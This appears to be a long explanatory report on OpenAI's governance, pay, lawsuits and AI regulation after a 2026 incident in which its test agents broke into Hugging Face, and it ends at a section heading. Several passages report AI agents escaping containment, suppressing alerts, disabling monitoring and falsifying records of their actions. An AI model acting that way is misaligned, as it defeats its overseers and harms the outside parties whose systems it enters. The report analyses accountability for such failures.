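If the company's directors ignored a serious warning, the Foundation could replace them. In September 2026, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed that month. If removing a director takes a simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four colleagues who might be judging their own conduct.

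OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to make the company's mission and commercial success "advance together" and to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings know the business better than outsiders would, and two separate boards could give managers conflicting orders. Sam Altman's return in 2023 also showed that formal control isn't enough without the company's support.

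But the Foundation can't give much of a second opinion on a decision that most of its directors helped make. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors were loyal mainly to the company. To prevent this, the agreements require directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers. The training may help directors recognize a conflict of interest, but it doesn't remove it.

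Six directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain's September review. Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince each run a company that is an OpenAI customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

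A director whose company depends on OpenAI's technology has a reason to avoid a fight with OpenAI's chief executive. A director with this kind of business tie won't necessarily favor haste, though, since customers also want reliable products.

No director is publicly known to have lost a seat because of the Hugging Face incident. The OpenAI Foundation added Vélez and Vince to both boards in July, and OpenAI announced the appointments on the same day it disclosed its part in the attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* links the appointments to preparations for a stock-market listing, which is a more likely explanation than the attack.

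Christiano's appointment looks more like a response to safety concerns, although the Foundation has not publicly linked it to the incident. He joined both the board and the SSC. Before leaving OpenAI in 2021, he helped develop a method for training AI models using people's ratings of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

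He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, OpenAI has published too little about the SSC's decisions for outsiders to judge the committee that way.

### The independent compensation committee

OpenAI Group's directors can dismiss executives or cut their pay. Under the California agreement, the company, but not the Foundation, must have a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors. This rule bars Altman and any other employee from the committee, but the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

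Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are the only three of the company's nine directors without any of the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain lists. They could form a compensation committee, but if only they counted as independent, the board would fall well short of the independent majority that the agreement requires. As of early September, OpenAI had not confirmed that the compensation committee existed or who sat on it. The agreement also requires an audit and risk committee, and Asianet Newsable reports that Vince was to chair the board's audit committee.

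The California agreement does not tie executive pay to safety clearance, contrary to an online claim. Neither the Delaware attorney general's published list of commitments nor Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents includes such a condition. The compensation committee could still adopt one voluntarily. Because Altman's salary is so small, the condition would have to apply to any shares he receives in the future.

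It is less clear from the published terms whether the SSC could demand such a condition. It oversees "safety and security processes and practices", and a bonus that rewards managers for rushing tests could arguably be one of them. The Foundation has a more reliable option, which is to appoint directors who favor linking pay to safety.

### Tax rules on excessive pay at charities

Charities must not be run for the private benefit of insiders. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reports that some lawyers wondered whether OpenAI's work might break this rule, although experts generally agreed that OpenAI had taken great care to comply. Two federal taxes also discourage excessive pay.

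One tax applies when a person with substantial influence over a charity receives more than their work is worth. Suppose the Foundation pays a chief executive $3 million for work worth $2 million. The executive must return the extra $1 million with interest and pay a tax of 25% of it, or $250,000. If the executive does not return the money in time, they owe a further $2 million in tax. Directors who knowingly approved the payment can also owe tax, up to a combined $20,000.

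The charity itself pays the other tax, which is generally 21% of an employee's pay above $1 million, even if the pay is reasonable. In the same example, the Foundation would owe $420,000. The calculation can include pay from related companies, but only for someone who also counts as the charity's employee. The tax therefore should not apply to the pay of most people who work only for OpenAI Group.

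The tax on excess benefits could matter more for Altman, because he sits on the Foundation's board. It also covers benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls. The Foundation owns less than half of OpenAI Group but appoints its whole board, so tax authorities could argue that it controls the company. If OpenAI Group gave Altman 1% of its shares, worth $12.5 billion at the latest valuation, the directors would need evidence that this was reasonable pay for his work, normally a comparison with pay at similar companies.

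Neither tax depends on the company's safety record. A large award in the year of a serious accident could still be reasonable if other companies paid their chief executives as much.

### The Foundation's financial interest

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year, its OpenAI holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's total included warrants, which are rights to obtain shares under set conditions. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion, excluding warrants.

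The warrant gives the Foundation an undisclosed number of additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this condition could encourage the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public, and could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models.

The long deadline makes this less worrying. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. Judging by OpenAI's funding rounds, its share price has slightly more than doubled since the restructuring, so it would need to rise by about 12% a year from now. A three-month delay would rarely decide whether it reaches the target. The temptation to hurry would be strongest if the price were just below the target near the deadline, or if the directors feared that a delay would let a competitor permanently take much of OpenAI's business.

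The Foundation's ordinary shares probably matter more. Whenever a release adds $10 billion to OpenAI's value, the Foundation gains about $2.2 billion. Its directors can't keep that money, and they aren't allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues. But the Foundation is a shareholder, and the directors might reason that another $2.2 billion for medical research would benefit humanity. The agreement makes no exception for charitable shareholders, so a stricter reading would require them to ignore this gain too. Nobody has publicly tested that reading in court.

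### Part-time members and no known oversight staff

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation has hired people mainly to give away money. In March 2026 it planned to give at least $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists new leaders for areas such as health, AI resilience, finance and operations.

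At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor similarly called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to conduct itself. But he left out the Foundation's legal responsibility to oversee the company.

The Foundation could easily afford oversight staff. Twenty engineers and investigators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of its planned grants. The Foundation may not have to pay them, because the company must provide staff, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Either the SSC has help that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, or the directors haven't used this right to get it.

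OpenAI now plans to rely more on outside evaluators. In November 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model secretly working against its developers.

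The evaluators could give the SSC evidence not selected by management. ITPro mentions public reports but not direct reporting to the committee. If the evaluators find a serious flaw during training, a report published months later would come too late for the SSC to stop the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes the company's safeguards, including sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protections against misuse after release. These safeguards address several of the failures behind the Hugging Face attack. But managers operate them, so the SSC still needs an independent way to check whether they work.

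### Two commitments due in October 2026

OpenAI was supposed to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, one year after the restructuring. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this commitment as Delaware describes it, because he and Kolter both serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

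His appointment less clearly satisfies California's agreement, which calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director who was already serving in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI promised in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which supports that reading. But an outsider with expertise in AI safety may do more for independent oversight than a longtime director who leaves the company's board.

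OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. The agreement sets no exact date for the first one, but Not For Private Gain expected it around the same anniversary. It had found no report by early September, but that was before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI published the report on time. The Foundation's tax filing would not be a substitute, because the company must report on its own progress.

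The agreement does not specify what safety information the report must include. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to disclose when the SSC delayed models, what staff told the committee about the Hugging Face incident, and how many people support the committee's work. OpenAI could publish much of this without revealing sensitive technical details. If the report covers only grants and new products, the public will still know very little about how the Foundation supervises the company.

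### *Musk v. Altman* and who can enforce a charity's purpose

Nobody owns a charity, so no shareholder can sue when its directors abandon its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice says the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The attorney general can sue, and directors sometimes can, but donors and members of the public usually can't.

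Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, but left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He argued that they had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it to build a business for private gain.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to block the restructuring while his case continued, but she later let his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust go to trial. An expert for Musk estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained between $79 billion and $134 billion. Before the trial, Musk asked for any money awarded to go to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and undo the restructuring.

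In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, and Musk got none of the remedies he sought.

The case shows that a major donor can sometimes get a charity's leaders into court, but it is a poor model for public enforcement. Few people have donated millions of dollars to an AI developer or could pay for years of litigation. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he could benefit from damaging OpenAI even if the charity gained nothing. He gave up any damages, which reduced that concern but did not remove it.

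An attorney general can sue without having donated to OpenAI, and the jury's finding about Musk's delay doesn't decide whether a state has sued in time. Under the October 2025 agreement, a San Francisco court handles disputes over OpenAI's commitments. The agreement sets no automatic fine for breaking them, so California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy. His November 2026 suit over OpenAI's safety failures separately tests what the state can do.

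The public still learned more about the SSC from Musk's suit than from OpenAI. Kolter disclosed the two formal delays, and Taylor described the Foundation, because they had to testify. The attorneys general may have learned as much in their private meetings, but they have not published what OpenAI told them.

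## What regulators, attorneys general and courts can order

Public officials can act without shareholders' agreement. A state attorney general can demand a developer's records, then ask a judge to fine the company or order it to change how it tests its models. By late November 2026, several states had subpoenaed or sued OpenAI, but no court had ruled on the year's break-ins.

| What officials can reach | Main powers | Use against AI developers |
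|---|---|---|
| Information | Subpoenas, hearings, mandatory incident reports | Several states have subpoenaed OpenAI |
| Money | Penalties, restitution, surrender of profits | Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024; US states are seeking penalties |
| Conduct | Injunctions, audits, product bans | Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023; California wants a court to order safer testing |
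| Individuals | Personal penalties, bans from office, recovery of pay | Florida is suing Sam Altman; no ban or recovery of pay is publicly known |

Both Italian actions concerned privacy. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, so within weeks of the block it gave people more control over their data. The fine came more than a year later, and OpenAI appealed.

### Subpoenas, letters and hearings

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and, at the end of that month, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state now accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI supplied public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders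 (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no judge has decided who is right.

During California's investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A lawsuit could reveal more, because the state can question executives under oath.

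OpenAI was under investigation before the attack. In June, 42 states demanded records about its advertising, its handling of health data and ChatGPT's treatment of children and older people (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

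After the attack, 15 states wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that such testing is safe. The letter can't compel OpenAI to stop testing, but a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks punishment in any later lawsuit. Alabama, which signed the letter, also issued a subpoena.

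Pennsylvania's announcement describes OpenAI's model as "released", although the attack happened during testing. This matters because some AI rules apply only once a company puts a model on the market. The 15 attorneys general are Republicans and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so the pressure comes from both parties.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Neither has published findings. A senator can't fine a company, but a hearing can embarrass its directors into acting. Wells Fargo's board cancelled $60 million of its executives' share awards a week after senators questioned the bank's chief executive.

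California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In January he had opened an investigation into people's use of xAI's Grok to make sexual images without the subjects' consent, according to his office.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later. The state has not named any executive or director.

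The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while it broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak.

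The other claim is public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares. People usually associate it with pollution or a blocked road. California argues that people with internet-connected computers shouldn't have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments, and that the danger of unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

Besides the Hugging Face hack, the state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

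Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That total comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the leading developers have found. It also pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. This defense has some force against the nuisance claim, because a judge may compare OpenAI's precautions with what was feasible at the time. It is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI misled people, because escapes at other companies don't make OpenAI's own promises accurate.

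The state also has good evidence that the danger was foreseeable. CBS News notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the company deliberately removed safeguards for its tests. But this doesn't show that OpenAI ignored a particular warning. The state will need to show what the company's staff and leaders knew in May and June, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

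California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta might therefore face political pressure to settle for changes that don't slow OpenAI down much.

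### How much OpenAI might pay

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

or $400,000 for the Foundation and the company together. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion brings in that much in about four minutes.

The total could be far larger if the court counts misleading statements instead of escapes. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation, so the final penalty covered roughly 240,000 violations. If California proved that OpenAI had misled a million customers and the judge counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. OpenAI would dispute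 that method, since many customers never read its safety statements.

California also wants restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it, and disgorgement, which takes away profits from illegal conduct. Although OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, disgorgement may take little from it, because the company was losing more than $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026 and a test that breaks into another company's servers doesn't earn revenue by itself. The state would have to show that the unsafe tests helped OpenAI make money from a later model, then separate their contribution from everything else that made the model profitable.

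Public nuisance suits can also be expensive for defendants, because a judge can make them pay to remove the hazard. In 2014 a California judge ordered three companies that had made or promoted lead paint to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the case began. For OpenAI, the equivalent might be paying to find and repair every outside system its agents entered.

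### What a judge could order OpenAI to change

An injunction would probably affect OpenAI more than a fine would. Bonta wants a court to make the company test and develop models safely, which would likely mean monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court and face further penalties.

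The remedies that the state and news organizations describe don't include replacing directors, creating a board committee or changing executive pay. But the request for "other equitable relief" is broad, and California law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition. A judge would still need a reason to think that better test environments were not enough. For example, evidence that executives hid warnings from the Safety and Security Committee would support an order that staff report escapes directly to the committee.

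OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem and that a judge shouldn't run a research laboratory. A vague order to "test safely" would be hard to enforce, and a very detailed one could become outdated within months. The court could deal with both difficulties by appointing an outside monitor with access to the test systems.

Changes to governance are more likely to come from a settlement, as they did at Facebook, now Meta. In 2019, the company settled a privacy case with the FTC by agreeing to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was following its privacy program, and faced civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Zuckerberg controlled most shareholder votes, but the settlement stopped him from removing the committee's members on his own.

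OpenAI and California could reach an agreement similar to the FTC's order against Meta, under which Altman would certify that tests of dangerous models are properly isolated. This would give him a personal reason to ask questions before signing, but it would not guarantee good conduct. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, which Meta disputed.

Private groups are also trying to change how developers work. Four days before California sued, the advocacy groups led by Irreplaceable Education Fund asked the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Their suit goes further than California's because they argue that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its models. Among other incidents, they cite a model's false tip to Philadelphia police, which the press attributed to Anthropic's Claude.

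The groups use the same Unfair Competition Law, but private plaintiffs can't collect its civil penalties. Unlike California's attorney general, they also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult for an organization that no agent attacked.

### When officials pursue executives personally

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The state wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for what the Florida Attorney General calls reckless and willful conduct. It alleges that he put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored repeated warnings from experts, and offered a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and violence.

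Florida is suing Altman and five OpenAI entities on ten counts, all still unproven, that include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It wants damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data about children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The lawsuit grew out of a criminal investigation that Florida began in April after a shooting at Florida State University.

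Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over similar harms from ChatGPT. The cases are separate but share the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). All these suits concern what the chatbot told its users, so even if the states win, the rulings may not establish who is responsible for an escape during a test.

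Executives are not automatically liable for everything their company does, so to hold Altman liable, Florida will need evidence that he took part in the conduct or knew about it and could have stopped it. Even if Florida succeeds, OpenAI might pay on his behalf. Delaware's restriction on covering a director's settlement applies to derivative suits, but a company can generally cover an executive's losses in a suit by an outsider if the executive acted in good faith. A finding of willful misconduct would make it much harder for OpenAI to cover Altman's losses.

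Regulators in other fields have imposed requirements on individuals that a company can't satisfy with money. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery service Drizly, the FTC issued an order in 2023 that bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he runs another company that collects many people's data, he must set up a security program there. A similar order against an AI executive could require secure testing at any developer the executive later led.

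The SEC can also change who runs a company. In 2018 Elon Musk settled the SEC's claim that he had misled investors about taking Tesla private. He paid $20 million and stepped down as chairman for three years, but remained chief executive. The SEC acted because of what he told investors, so an AI developer's leader would risk the same penalties only for misleading investors about safety, not simply for running a dangerous test.

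Bank regulators have the widest powers over individuals. In 2020 John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again. In 2023 his former colleague Carrie Tolstedt agreed to a $17 million penalty and a ban from banking. Wells Fargo's board had already taken back pay from both of them. No US agency has comparable authority over people who run AI developers.

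### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law that covers the most advanced models. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. It must also cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

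It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which this one did not. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could argue that this happened, because METR found that some agents falsified records of their actions. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the amount in California's suit, but accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim for them.

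New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety plan but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A short deadline doesn't help while a company is unaware of its own role, as OpenAI was for a week after the attack.

Neither state requires developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois's SB 315 reportedly does. An auditor could check whether alerts reach the people named in a safety plan. A weakness in that process let OpenAI's agents continue after 27 June.

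The EU AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, restrict its sale and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on a released model, GPT-5.6, and a more capable unreleased one, so part of the attack might fall outside the law.

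Developers that sign an EU code of practice promise to define who is responsible for serious risks, from the board down to the staff, and to give those people enough resources. They also promise a healthy risk culture, which can include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

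OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord in September 2026. They agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The promise of a committee is the least demanding, because several signatories already had one. The board could learn something new from an outside audit if the company lets the auditor choose what to examine.

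### Executive pay in AI laws and bills

None of these laws sets executives' pay, requires a company to defer it or lets officials recover it after an accident. The EU code comes closest because it addresses incentives, which include bonuses, but a company can comply without changing its chief executive's pay. The restructuring agreements give attorneys general regular meetings with OpenAI but no say over pay.

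No widely discussed AI bill would do so either. Reuters reports that members of Congress are debating mandatory security audits of the most powerful models. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before release. Companies that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, but their executives would keep their bonuses.

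After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Senate committee voted 21 to 2 for the RECOUP Act, which would have let regulators take back up to two years of pay from senior executives of failed banks, but it never became law. An AI version would need a trigger other than failure, because a developer can cause enormous harm to others without going bankrupt. California's wildfire law offers a model for linking pay to public safety. It gives PG&E better protection against claims if the state approves the company's pay plan.

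### How the UK holds bankers responsible

The UK created its Senior Managers Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis showed how hard it was to hold individual bankers responsible for failures. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance, and the bank must give regulators a written statement of the manager's responsibilities, such as risk, finance or computer systems. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they prove that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

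Parliament originally passed a stricter rule that would have required the manager to prove she had acted reasonably. The government dropped it before it took effect, partly because of concerns about fairness.

UK banks must also delay paying at least 40% of large bonuses for senior staff, and be able to cancel them after serious misconduct or a major failure of risk management. In October 2025 the regulators roughly halved the delay for senior managers, to four years. Banks must be able to recover bonuses for seven years after awarding them, or up to ten if an investigation is still open. For a $5 million bonus, a bank would hold back at least $2 million and could reclaim the rest after paying it.

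One British case closely resembles a failed AI test. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that didn't work properly, and many people could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. They did not have to show that he intended any harm. But his fine came five years after the failure and was small for a senior banker, and the chief executive was not fined.

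### The case for and against copying the UK rules

Under rules like the UK's, a senior manager at an AI developer would be responsible for keeping agents contained during tests. If OpenAI had named such a manager, she would have had a strong reason to make sure that on-call staff told her about the port sweep of 27 June. She could not easily have defended herself by saying that nobody told her, because a reasonable manager would have set up a way to hear about it. This incentive to stay informed is a better reason to copy the UK rules than the ability to punish someone afterward.

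Deferring bonuses for longer would also help because investigations can be slow. California's lawsuit may take years, and a four-year delay would let the compensation committee wait for the evidence before deciding whether to cancel unpaid bonuses.

There is little proof that the UK regime prevents failures. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said the rules had improved individuals' behavior, but banks have a reason to tell their regulator that its policy works. Banks also became safer after the crisis for other reasons, such as larger reserves. In 2025 the UK government proposed simplifying the rules after firms complained about paperwork and slow approvals.

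Critics worry that managers who are personally liable may spend their time documenting decisions, refuse jobs with unclear responsibilities or demand higher salaries to make up for the risk. An AI developer might also make its head of safety the person most exposed to liability while the chief executive keeps control of the budget and the release date. The law could prevent this by making the chief executive responsible for giving the head of safety enough staff and the authority to stop a test.

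The threat of a ban works in banking because nobody can take a senior job at a UK bank without regulators' approval. Anyone can run an AI developer, so a government would first have to require licenses or approval for developers' leaders. It would also have to define what counts as reasonable steps. That is harder than in banking, where regulators have decades of experience with failures, because AI developers are still working out how to contain a model that looks for flaws in its own test environment.

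Deferred pay and other pay penalties would barely affect founders. A ban on running the company would affect them more. Musk, Zuckerberg or Amodei could keep every share but could not use their votes or wealth to overturn the ban.

A legislature could adopt the written statement of responsibilities without the rest of the UK regime. California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe their internal governance. The state could also require them to name the executive responsible for containing agents during tests, and require that executive to certify each year that staff can stop a test without waiting for permission.

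## Pressure from employees and the public

The people who run a dangerous test are often the first to know that something is wrong with it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, say that two OpenAI employees raised concerns with executives months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, the employees said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. If this is accurate, the employees had the information an outside director would have needed, but they had no power to stop the tests.

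### Why employees have influence, and why they keep quiet

When a senior researcher leaves OpenAI, the company loses years of experience, often to a competitor, while a customer who cancels ChatGPT costs it only a small monthly fee. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. In November 2023, employees' threat to leave en masse was enough to bring Sam Altman back as OpenAI's chief executive.

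Employees have also changed what a developer sells. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyze military drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Many employees own shares, so a serious accident could cost them much of their wealth. This gives them a reason to warn their managers, but a much weaker one to tell the public. Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of vested shares and expects another $3 million to vest over the next two years. She tells a newspaper about a failed test, and the company's value falls by 1.1%, the average loss that Kamiya and colleagues found after thefts of customers' financial data. Her vested shares lose $33,000. If the company fires her, she loses the unvested $3 million, about 90 times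 as much.

Employees of a private company depend on it even after they leave, because they usually need its permission to sell their shares. A stock-market listing weakens that hold. Once any lock-up has ended, a former Anthropic employee can sell on Nasdaq whatever the company thinks of her. (Anthropic's current employees also have a formal vote on a few matters through their Class E shares.)

### OpenAI's exit papers

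Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and gave them about two months to sign. If they refused, it could cancel equity that had already vested. The agreement also required them to keep the promise secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He said he gave up his equity so he could criticize the company later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

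The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, and Altman apologized the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it should never have been in the papers. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. The signature doesn't prove that he was lying, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but it made him responsible for the policy. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and told them their equity was safe.

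Few outside demands on OpenAI have succeeded as quickly as this one. The evidence was in writing, so the company could not dispute it, and anyone considering a job there had reason to worry about the same clause. OpenAI also lost little by giving in, since it said it had never carried out the threat it withdrew.

The safety researchers who resigned that spring achieved less. Transformer counted eight recent departures by people known for their concerns about safety. One was Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control future, much more capable AI. He complained that products had taken priority over safety, and that his team was short of computing power even though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI responded by closing the team and moving its work into other groups. Employees can draw attention by resigning in protest only once, and doing so leaves fewer critics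 inside the company.

### The July 2026 letter and the resignations at Anthropic

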